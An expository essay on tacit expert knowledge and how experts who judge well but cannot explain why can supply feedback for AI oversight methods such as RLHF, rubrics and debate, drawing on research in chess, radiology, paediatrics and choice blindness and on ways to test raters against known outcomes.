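# Getting oversight feedback from experts who judge well but cannot explain why

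## What does it mean to judge well without being able to say why?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what a person does or decides but cannot be fully put into words by that person. Experienced doctors, chess masters, editors and firefighters seem to have a good deal of it. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train and test AI systems on human judgments, and in many of their methods they also ask people for reasons. An expert who is right but cannot say why is suited to only some of these methods.

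*Intuitive Decision Making* (2015), an article in the aviation trade magazine BCA, retells an often-repeated story of an expert who judged well without being able to say why. A fire lieutenant led a hose crew into a house with what looked like a kitchen fire at the back. The crew sprayed the fire, but it flared up again. He thought the water should have done more, so he pulled the men back into the living room to regroup. There he felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor they had been standing on collapsed as soon as they left. Fire was burning in a basement that he had no reason to suspect existed. He attributed his order to a "sixth sense" that he said every skilled commander has.

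His order was a verdict, a judgment given without reasons. The fire's persistence was a cue, a feature of the case that influences a verdict whether or not the expert is aware of it. He had noticed this cue, but he could not explain how he got from a kitchen fire that would not go out to the need to leave the building. This is one anecdote, and people retell it because the floor fell in, whereas they don't write up hunches that emptied a sound house.

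### Knowing more than one can tell

Discussions of this question usually start with *The Tacit Dimension*, in which the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a huge crowd, but almost nobody can describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

Few people dispute that much. Polanyi also made the stronger claim that all explicit knowledge depends on a tacit skill in using it. He argued that a student with drawings of a thousand thin slices through the human body would have all the data on where the organs lie, but still wouldn't know their arrangement as a surgeon does. This argument is slightly odd, because the slices, given their order and spacing, completely determine the arrangement, and it is hard to see why that shouldn't count as putting it into words and pictures. But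 Polanyi is partly right, because someone still has to assemble the slices and recognise a real organ as the one in the drawing, and adding another drawing wouldn't remove the need for that skill. Applying written standards of quality takes the same kind of skill. "The argument is well organised" is a fine criterion, but readers can only apply it if they can recognise a well-organised argument.

The sociologist Harry Collins later split tacit knowledge into kinds, according to what stands in the way of telling.

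Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because they are keeping it secret or because nobody realises that the listener lacks it. For a long time, Western laboratories could not reproduce a Moscow group's measurements on sapphire, and they grew suspicious of them. This changed when scientists from both sides made the measurements together.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain, such as how to ride a bicycle. The rider can't describe it, though a scientist who studied riders might be able to. When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread machine in 1985, one of its software developers apprenticed herself to a hotel baker and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers spent a year getting a prototype to copy the motion.

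Collective tacit knowledge, such as how to use a language properly, belongs to a community. Collins could not see how anyone would make it explicit. An editor's sense that a phrase has started to sound dated is probably of this kind, and interviewing the editor in more depth would not turn it into a rule that holds for long.

### How practice produces it

The best-known evidence on the source of such knowledge comes from chess, where ratings measure skill and an experimenter can set out the whole problem on a board.

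In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot (1978) first looked for what makes a chess master in the players' reasoning. He had five grandmasters and five players from the class below master think aloud over the same position. The deepest line each player calculated averaged 6.8 half-moves for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the weaker group (a half-move is one player's turn). The grandmasters considered an average of 4.2 different first moves, and the others considered 3.4. The transcripts were therefore similar on these measures, but four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, and none of the five weaker players did.

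De Groot concluded that the difference arose earlier, in how a master sees the board, and in 1944 he tested this. He showed four players positions from obscure master games for between 2 and 15 seconds each and asked them to reproduce the positions from memory. The players were the grandmaster Max Euwe, de Groot himself, a city champion and a weaker club player. Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the available points, the city champion 68% and the club player 51%. When the experimenter asked Euwe whether he had seen the pieces one at a time, he replied that he always saw them in complexes. One player per class is limited evidence, and de Groot was his own subject, but he gave the weaker players slightly longer looks at some positions, which should have narrowed the gap.

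Chess masters do not seem to simply have better memories than other players. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds. On the first try, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

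Their explanation was chunking. Masters and beginners can both hold only a few items in short-term memory, perhaps five, but an item may be a single piece for a beginner and is a familiar group of four or five for a master. A castled king and the pawns that shelter it, for example, become one unit in memory after years of play. Chase and Simon counted pieces placed within about two seconds of each other as one chunk, and treated a longer pause as the start of the next. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later re-test, found the two-second boundary robust, though its masters used much larger chunks than the one master in the 1973 study. A master is usually estimated to have memorized some 50,000 chunks.

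Textbooks tend to overstate the random-board result by saying that stronger players have no advantage at all. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest on random boards in all but one, the 1973 study. The advantage is small, roughly one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five on positions from real games. If anything, this supports the chunking account, since a player who knows more patterns will find more of them by chance on a random board.

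A chess master can recite the variations he calculated, but his knowledge is tacit when it comes to why those moves came to mind and the other legal ones did not, and he is much less able to explain that. Chase and Simon thought this perceptual step was too fast, and probably too inaccessible to introspection, for any player to describe accurately. In their view, practice had turned slow, conscious deduction into something the master just sees.

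People disagree about how much of chess skill depends on this kind of judgment. Exeter Chess Club's *Chess and Psychology*, a survey written for club players, describes the psychologist Dennis Holding's argument that strong players also search deeper and faster than weak ones, even in random positions. It adds that de Groot compared players' reasoning on only one position, which was perhaps unusually hard for the weaker group. If Holding is right, more of the skill is calculation, which players can put into words.

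Firefighters seem to work in a similar way. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that in over 80% of the cases they studied, the commander recognised the situation as typical and went straight to the typical response. Commanders showed any sign of weighing two options against each other in under 12% of cases. Much of the evidence in this research is what commanders told interviewers afterwards, which is an awkward source because the process may be partly hidden from them.

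### Four situations that look alike from outside

An expert who gives no reasons when asked could be in any of four situations, and observers can't tell which from the lack of reasons alone.

The expert may have no access to the reasons for a judgment, as when a chess master judges a position at first glance. Pressing him for reasons doesn't help, because he has nothing to report, and it may do harm if he offers something plausible anyway. An expert's stated reason for a verdict may or may not be what produced it.

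In other cases, the expert has access to what she is judging by but no words for it. A mechanic, for example, might hear a certain roughness in an engine and be able to recognize it again tomorrow, but have no name for it. She can still point to it, play a recording of it, or sort engines by whether they have it. Someone else may then find the word, as the developer did with the baker's twist.

Sometimes an expert can put the reason for a judgment into words, but the listener can't use it. The Exeter survey repeats an imaginary conversation, from a book by Hartston and Wason, in which a weaker player keeps asking what is wrong with his move. The stronger player finally tells him that it isn't the sort of move one plays in this sort of position. That may well be the true reason, and another master would understand it at once because both know the same stock of positions, but it doesn't help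 the weaker player.

A confident judgment may also have no good reasons behind it. An interviewer who warms to candidates who resemble him can be as sure of himself as the lieutenant was. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from opposing schools of thought, start from the fact that professional intuition is sometimes marvellous and sometimes flawed. They argue that its likely quality depends on how predictable the environment is and how much chance the person has had to learn its regularities.

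Each situation calls for a different response. If experts have no access to their reasons, it makes sense to collect their verdicts and study those. If they lack the words, demonstrations or a new vocabulary can help. If they have words that the listener can't use, the listener needs better training. If a verdict has no sound basis, it should be discarded. The expert's confidence isn't enough to identify such a verdict, so an observer usually needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer to the case, established independently of the verdict.

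Some experts who seem unable to explain a judgment can also do so when asked about a specific case. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalls a firefighter who insisted that he never made decisions. Klein got him to describe his last fire and asked why he had gone into the house instead of working from outside. The man said that he obviously had to go in, because spraying from outside would have driven the fire deeper into the building. He had a good reason, but he had never thought of it as one because he had never seen a second option.

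### What the supervision of AI requires from the judge

A large language model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it further to shape its behaviour. Much of this training uses judgments of the model's outputs, and developers use similar judgments to evaluate the finished system.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, the model writes two answers to the same request and a human judge picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score an answer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted scores. The judge never needs to explain a choice. The reward model can pick up any feature of the answers that helps predict the choices, including cues the judge never noticed, which can be helpful or harmful.

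Other methods need more from the judge. For a rubric, someone has to write a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or another model uses to grade an output. A rubric for a medical answer might add points for advising emergency care and subtract points for naming a wrong dose. A critique describes what is wrong with a particular output, and either the judge or an AI may write it. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. Two examples are debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and decomposition, which splits a large question into pieces that a person can handle.

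| Method | What the judge does | What the judge must have |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison or overall score, as in RLHF | Picks the better output or gives a number | A verdict |
| Labelling cases for an evaluation | Marks each case, for example as acceptable or not | A verdict |
| Writing a critique | Says what is wrong with this output | A stated reason |
| Writing a rubric | Lists criteria and weights in advance | Stated reasons that hold across cases |
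| Grading with someone else's rubric | Decides whether each criterion is met | A separate verdict on each criterion |
| Reviewing an AI's critique | Decides whether the objection is sound | The ability to check a reason |
| Marking an AI's reasoning step by step | Finds the steps that fail | The ability to check a reason |
| Debate | Decides which side argued better | Usually, the ability to check reasons |
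| Decomposition | Answers or checks the pieces | Verdicts on parts, and often the ability to check how they combine |

Plain comparisons require only a choice, so experts who can't explain their judgments can still provide them. These experts became a problem as developers added methods that use reasons. Developers had grounds for adding them, since a single choice between two answers carries very little information. It doesn't show a developer what to fix, and it helps little when the task is beyond the judge. A second person can check a reason, and the reason can apply to cases the expert never saw.

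An expert who cannot explain his own judgments may also struggle to find the flaw in someone else's reasoning, although checking reasons is sometimes easier for him than producing them. For example, a chess master who reads a ten-step argument for a bad move may be certain that the move is bad and still find no step that he can fault. That certainty is enough if he is asked only for a comparison, but it doesn't help him if he is asked which step fails.

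## When can a verdict without reasons be trusted?

A chess master who is certain that a move is bad, or a doctor who dislikes an AI's medical answer, may be worth listening to even if they can't explain why. An outsider can decide whether to trust such experts by checking whether they had a fair chance to learn the skill, and by testing them on cases where the answer is already known.

### Where intuition can become skilled

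In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back something stored in the expert's memory, which supplies the answer. Their two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment follow from this definition. The environment must contain cues that have a stable relationship to what the expert is judging, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn them.

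An environment can have stable cues and still be full of chance. Poker players often lose good bets, but good bets win more often than bad ones, so players can learn to recognise them. Stock pickers can't learn in the same way, because if public information showed that a stock was cheap, traders would already have bid it up. Experience doesn't seem to help with long-term political forecasting either, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

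Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true. Milder versions of this are probably common. An editor sees how the books she accepted sell but hardly ever learns how the rejected ones would have done, and her publisher may spend more on promoting the books she likes.

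A person's profession is only a rough guide to whether these conditions hold. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations whose experienced members perform well, such as livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, and others whose members perform badly, such as stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think expertise is usually uneven in this way. An AI developer who recruits doctors to judge a model's answers therefore can't assume they have learned this particular task.

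Asking experts how sure they are doesn't solve the problem. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but the feeling persisted. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so weak, repetitive evidence can feel strong. Klein had studied experts, such as engineers and weather forecasters, who seemed to know their limits better, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly for mistakes. Even so, he and Kahneman agreed that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

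### What radiologists see in half a second

Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told WBUR (2016) that people who search images for a living often say of an image, "I just know it's bad." He and his colleagues tested this on radiologists.

In *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues ran four experiments with 49 breast radiologists. In the basic version, the radiologist saw a pair of mammograms for half a second, followed by a white outline of the breasts. The radiologist then clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality and rated the case from 0 (clearly abnormal) to 100 (clearly normal). The researchers used only subtle abnormalities.

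When both images came from the same woman, the radiologists' average d' was 1.14. This number, pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a judge separates two kinds of case, and 0 means chance. With a neutral threshold, a d' of 1.14 corresponds to judging about 72% of each kind correctly. The radiologists could tell that something was wrong but had almost no idea where, since only 21% of their clicks landed on the abnormality, compared with 18% expected from random clicks.

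The radiologists even did better than chance, with a d' of 0.59, when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with an abnormality in the other. Evans and colleagues concluded that the radiologists were picking up some texture spread through the tissue. Their ratings had almost no correlation with breast density, the obvious candidate. The signal was mostly in the fine detail of the image, but the researchers could not identify it more precisely either.

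This skill seems to need practice, as Kahneman and Klein's account would predict. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, people without medical training performed at chance on mammograms even with unlimited time. The practice can apparently be short if it is well designed. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 novices trained briefly on images of tissue and could then detect abnormal ones at better than chance from a half-second view.

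Verdicts can be better than chance and still too unreliable to trust. Only about 3 in 1,000 women who attend screening have breast cancer. If radiologists screened 10,000 women at a glance and correctly classified 72% of those with cancer and 72% of those without, they would catch about 21 of the 30 cancers and raise false alarms about some 2,800 healthy women.

Individual judgments from a glimpse are also unstable. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, showed 39 readers the same 160 mammograms for half a second each, then again about seven weeks later in a different order. Overall accuracy hardly changed: a randomly chosen cancer case got a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen normal one about 73% of the time in the first round and 72% in the second. But the typical reader's two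 ratings of the same image agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the similar accuracy came partly from being right about different women in each round.

Readers' strongest suspicions were informative. Cancers and normal cases each made up a quarter of the images, and the 20 that a reader found most suspicious included, on average, 11 cancers and 2 normal cases. The 20 that a reader found least suspicious included 5 cancers and 4 normal cases, which is about what a random draw would give. A radiologist should therefore take a strong bad feeling about an image seriously, but keep looking even without one.

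### Gut feelings about sick children

A half-second glimpse is an artificial task. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) studied hunches in ordinary practice, using records of 3,890 children seen by family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of how serious the illness was and any gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. Twenty-one of the children were later hospitalised with serious infections.

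The most useful group for judging hunches is the 3,369 children whose illness the doctors had assessed as not serious. Six of them turned out to have a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about 46 of the children, including two of those six, so the feeling was about 25 times as common among the seriously ill children as among the others. Acting on it could have caught two of the six missed cases, but would also have raised 44 false alarms.

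That is impressive for a feeling with no stated reason, but about 96% of these gut feelings were wrong, because serious infections were so rare. Van den Bruel and colleagues sensibly recommend treating a gut feeling as grounds for a full examination and a second opinion. The result depends on two children, and the 95% confidence interval for the figure of 25 runs from about 8 to 82.

Much of the doctors' insight may have come from the parents. Apart from a history of convulsions, which was rare, the strongest influence on gut feeling was a parent's concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones. Experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings that went against their clinical assessment than junior doctors did, and those feelings were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that experienced doctors had absorbed the warning signs into their ordinary assessments. Family doctors may also see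 too few serious infections to learn much from them.

Later studies were less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covers 518 clinicians and 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections in England. Gut feeling made clinicians more likely to prescribe antibiotics and to refer children to hospital, but it did not predict which children would come back after the researchers adjusted for other factors. This is a severe test. The adjustment removes any predictive value a hunch gets from summing up signs the researchers had already recorded, so a hunch could fail the test and still be a good verdict.

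*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of children with fever, found that a clinician's bad feeling was of limited use, especially when the clinician was a trainee. A feeling of reassurance did predict that a child had no serious bacterial infection. With mammograms, the bad feeling was the more useful of the two. There is therefore no general rule about which feeling to trust, and someone has to check both for the task in question.

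### Formulas against clinicians

A long-running case against expert intuition began in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, were predicting outcomes such as reoffending and academic success. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

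Nearly half a century later, Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the research on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, formulas were more accurate in 63 of the 136 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

Kahneman and Klein point out that most of the tasks behind these results were noisy or very complex and that the formulas were often wrong too, so the results don't show that clinicians overlook strong cues. Formulas have an advantage because they can pick out weak cues and weigh them the same way every time. People given the same case twice often reach different conclusions, which is also why a statistical model of one clinician's verdicts can outperform the clinician.

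If developers want to predict whether patients will relapse or borrowers will default, and they have good records of what happened to similar people, a formula will probably do better than an expert's hunch. But a formula needs a sound list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that don't change much. Nobody has all of that for judging whether an essay is well written or a chatbot handled a distressed user well. People seem to be worse at combining information than at gathering it, so an expert can still be the best source of the ratings that go into a formula.

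### Whether more time helps

If expertise is mostly recognition, an expert's first answer should be nearly as good as a considered one. Moxley and colleagues (2012) tested this by giving chess players five minutes on each position and comparing the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. *Intuition in chess* reports that stronger players already named better first moves, but that in complex positions players of all levels tended to improve their choice by thinking longer. It also objects that players in such experiments usually spend a couple of minutes getting their bearings before they name any move, so even the "first" move isn't pure intuition.

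There is also evidence for recognition in chess. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster played only slightly below his usual rated skill when he faced about half a dozen grandmasters at once, with little time for each move. But Raab et al. found no clear advantage for the first move that came to mind among somewhat lower-rated players. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) examined moves by 20 grandmasters and seven world champions in high-stakes matches. The news site Silicon Canals reports that serious time pressure made blunders more likely even at this level.

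*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* reports that the longer professional chess players spent on a move, the less likely it was to be the one a chess engine rated best. According to Neuroscience News, this held even after the researchers accounted for the complexity of the position. This is probably because players spend longer on positions they personally find difficult, so their slower moves can be worse even if the extra thought improved them.

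Experts should therefore have as much time as they want, and the time they take is worth recording. A slow verdict may deserve less weight, but hurrying the expert would probably make it worse.

### Testing an expert who gives no reasons

Reputation is a poor substitute for testing whether an expert judges well. *An introduction to the second edition of the Cambridge Handbook*, a standard reference work on expertise, warns that people regarded as experts by their peers are sometimes no better than novices at central tasks such as picking stocks or treating psychotherapy patients. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, instead look for superior performance that the expert can reproduce, which can be tested without asking the expert to explain their judgments.

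The basic method is to seed the expert's ordinary work with unmarked cases whose outcomes the tester knows. Those outcomes should come from something like a biopsy or later follow-up, not a colleague's opinion, which may contain the same mistakes. The cases should also be hard, like the cancers in Gandomkar and colleagues' set, each of which one of two screening radiologists had missed. The test is meant to justify trusting the expert on cases whose outcomes are unknown, and it can only do that if the seeded cases resemble them.

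The percentage of correct verdicts is a misleading score, because it mixes the ability to tell cases apart with the willingness to raise an alarm. Signal detection theory separates them. It assumes that each case gives the rater an impression of how bad it is, and that the rater flags the case if this impression passes some threshold. Impressions of good and bad cases form two overlapping bell curves, and d' is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations:

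d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of bad cases the rater flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good cases the rater flags. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A second formula, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], describes the rater's threshold for flagging. Zero is neutral, and a negative number means the rater is quick to flag.

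Suppose a developer wants doctors to flag dangerous medical answers from an AI model. The developer gives two doctors the same 200 seeded answers, of which 100 contain a dangerous error and 100 are sound.

| | Dangerous answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Correct verdicts | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Doctor B | 95 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 72.5% | 1.64 | −0.82 |

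For Doctor A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives a d' of 1.68. The two doctors are about equally good at telling dangerous answers from sound ones, although Doctor A looks clearly better by percentage correct. Doctor B flags answers more readily. The developer could ask Doctor B to be stricter, or welcome the extra caution if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

A test like this needs a fair number of cases. With 100 of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for Doctor A's d' runs from about 1.3 to 2.1. With 20 of each kind and the same hit and false alarm rates, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 2.6, too wide to rank most doctors.

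A flag is also less likely to be right when errors are rare. If 1% of the model's everyday answers are dangerous, then out of 1,000 answers Doctor A would flag 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 198 of the 990 sound ones. Only about 4% of the flags would be right, roughly the same as for the Flemish doctors' gut feelings. This assumes that Doctor A keeps the same threshold, but people often flag less readily when they rarely see a bad case.

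Seeded questions can also show how much weight to give experts who answer with estimates. In a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis, experts state a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each unknown quantity, including some whose true values the tester already knows. If an expert is well calibrated, then out of 20 known values, about 1 should fall below the 5th percentile, 1 above the 95th, and 9 between each of these and the median. An overconfident expert might have 6 below the 5th percentile and 6 above the 95th. The chance of a mismatch at least that large from a well-calibrated expert is close to one in a million. Cooke uses this probability as a calibration score and multiplies it by a second score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower and so more informative. The product is the expert's weight when an analyst combines several experts'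 estimates, and experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight.

### Why consistency is not enough

In many fields nobody knows the right answers, so testers have to check whether an expert gives the same verdict when she sees the same case twice. If she says yes once and no once, one of those verdicts must be wrong. An expert who contradicts herself on 20% of the repeated cases is therefore wrong in at least 10% of her verdicts on them.

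The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio extends this idea to scores. It divides discrimination, meaning how much a rater's scores differ between cases, by inconsistency, meaning how much they differ when the same case comes round again. For n cases that the rater scores r times each:

- Discrimination = r × (the sum of squared differences between each case's average score and the overall average) ÷ (n − 1)
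- Inconsistency = (the sum of squared differences between each score and the average for its case) ÷ [n × (r − 1)]

Suppose a rater scores four essays twice, giving them 1 and 3, 4 and 4, 6 and 6, and 9 and 7. The averages are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so discrimination is 2 × 20 ÷ 3, or about 13.3. Inconsistency is 4 ÷ 4, or 1, so the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is about 13.3. A rater who scored at random would usually get a ratio of around 1.

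A low ratio is a good reason to distrust a rater, but a high one is only weak evidence of good judgment. Someone who scored essays purely by length would give each essay the same score every time and get an infinite ratio.

The same thing can happen with real expertise. Suppose all 20 dangerous answers that Doctor A missed recommend a dose that was standard when she trained but that later research showed to be harmful. She passes these answers again a month later, and so does a colleague who trained with her. A developer who relied on repeats and second opinions would count these wrong verdicts among her most dependable. Checking her verdicts against the seeded outcomes reveals the mistake, particularly if the developer looks at which errors she misses as well as how many.

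Evans and colleagues' mammograms are a real example of agreement that does not track the outcome. Two radiologists rated the density of each breast, and their ratings correlated moderately, at 0.56 for left breasts and 0.43 for right ones. But using those ratings to pick out the abnormal cases would have given a d' of only 0.26. The radiologists had made no mistake, since their task was to rate density, but their agreement wasn't evidence about cancer.

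Adding raters doesn't remove an error they share. When Gandomkar and colleagues averaged the ratings of all 39 readers, agreement between the two rounds rose to 0.96, but it could have risen as much if all the readers had been responding to something irrelevant.

An editor's or critic's verdict may have no equivalent of a biopsy to check it against. A tester can still plant a fault, for example by removing a paragraph that an argument depends on, and check whether the editor prefers the original. This provides some ground truth, but only about faults that someone else could think of and describe.

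## What happens when experts are asked for reasons anyway?

When nobody can check an editor's verdict against an outcome, it is natural to ask her why she reached it. She will usually give a reason that sounds sensible, but it may not be what produced the verdict, and the effort of finding it may change the verdict. Changing the verdict can be worse than misleading readers with a false reason, because the original verdict may have been right.

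### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said it had not.

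They also recount a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the hint had helped. One psychology professor credited a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier gave some people a useless hint before the useful one, and all of them credited the useless hint and said the useful one hadn't helped.

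Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons infer what would plausibly have caused their response, much as an observer would, rather than recalling what happened in their minds. The reasons they give are therefore correct when the real cause is prominent and plausible, and wrong otherwise. This makes asking experts a poor way to learn their tacit cues. A doctor who rejects an AI's answer will probably mention accuracy or missing warnings, which the developer could have guessed, and leave out the unusual cue that only she responds to.

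These experiments can't show how often stated reasons are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be mistaken. They add, though, that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that many such studies ask about the wrong thing. Shoppers who look at stockings from left to right may move on to the next pair whenever it seems no worse than the last. Position then affects the choice only by setting the order, and a shopper who says she wasn't considering position is right. This is a good objection, but anyone who thought they saw a difference in quality between identical stockings was still wrong. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness weaken much of the evidence for unconscious influences,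 but reply that Newell and Shanks understate what remains. According to Dewey, in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Newell and Shanks argued in a 2023 book that much of the evidence for unconscious influences fails to replicate.

### Explaining a choice one never made

The stocking and cord experiments show only that a group of people misreported their reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect this in individuals. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. Behind each photograph was a hidden card showing the other face. On some trials, the experimenter laid the pictures down and slid the hidden card across, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant then picked up a picture of the face they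 had just rejected and explained the choice.

Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. They noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers also counted suspicions reported afterwards. They noticed swaps no more often when the two faces looked very different.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them just as detailed, emotional and certain as the ordinary ones. Some explanations could only have been about the wrong face. One participant had chosen a blonde woman but said it was because of her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, such as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had picked her because she smiled. Participants therefore sometimes still gave their real reason, but it was impossible to tell when from how confident they were. The researchers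 named the effect choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the swap with 50 online workers who were comparing AI answers, as raters do for RLHF. Each worker picked the better answer from each of 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, labeled as their selection, and asked them to justify it. Workers objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One worker chose an explanation of how the planet Venus might have given Lucifer the name "morning star", was then shown an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and praised that answer as specific and accurate.

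The 91% figure for undetected swaps probably overstates how often people missed them. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker explicitly wrote that this wasn't the answer they had chosen, so complaints about its quality didn't count. Nine workers who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a 2025 study by Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, also reports pupil and behavioural evidence that people covertly detect some swaps they don't mention.

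The workers may not have cared much about their choices, either. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, and coin flips would have matched about half. People notice more swaps when they start with firm views. In an earlier study of moral attitudes that Wu cites, they caught between a third and a half. A doctor who rejected an answer because it recommended a lethal dose would probably notice if a form said she had approved it. Neither the face study nor Wu's tested experts in their own field.

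The human experiment shows that a fluent, confident justification is poor evidence that the writer had that reason when choosing. It doesn't quite support Wu's conclusion that the labels used in RLHF are themselves unstable, because the software had recorded each worker's real choice before the swap, and ordinary annotation software doesn't swap answers. Later verdicts may still be at some risk, since Wu cites a follow-up study in which people's swapped preferences for faces carried over into their next choices.

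An expert's stated reason can be true of the case even if it isn't what led to her verdict. If a doctor says that an answer recommends too high a dose, a developer can look up the dose and correct the answer, whether or not the dose was what bothered her. The actual cause matters when the developer wants to predict her other verdicts. The developer can test whether the stated reason was the cause by changing only the cue she named and seeing whether she, or a similar expert who hasn't seen the case, judges the answer differently. If correcting the dose doesn't change the verdict, the dose probably wasn't the main reason.

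### When giving reasons changes the verdict

The best-known evidence that explaining a judgment can damage it comes from a study of strawberry jam ratings. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate several brands and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who simply rated the jams.

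In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, perhaps because these are easier to put into words. Evaluating many attributes seems to worsen choices in a different way, by making the options look more alike. An editor who has to score each essay on a dozen qualities before giving an overall verdict could become less sure of a difference between essays that she saw at once.

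The students were not jam experts, however, and someone who describes flavours for a living might have better criteria ready. A changed opinion also isn't always worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that opinions formed after reflection might be better informed and less impulsive, but argue that reflecting on reasons can still leave people worse off.

Describing something can also interfere with recognising it, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. In the original 1990 experiment, people watched a video of a simulated bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of a line-up. Those who had described him did 25% worse than those who had listed American states and their capitals. Other researchers had trouble repeating the result, so many laboratories reran the experiment to a common plan. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, found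 that people who described the robber immediately after the video were only 4% less likely to identify him, while those who described him 20 minutes later were 16% less likely to.

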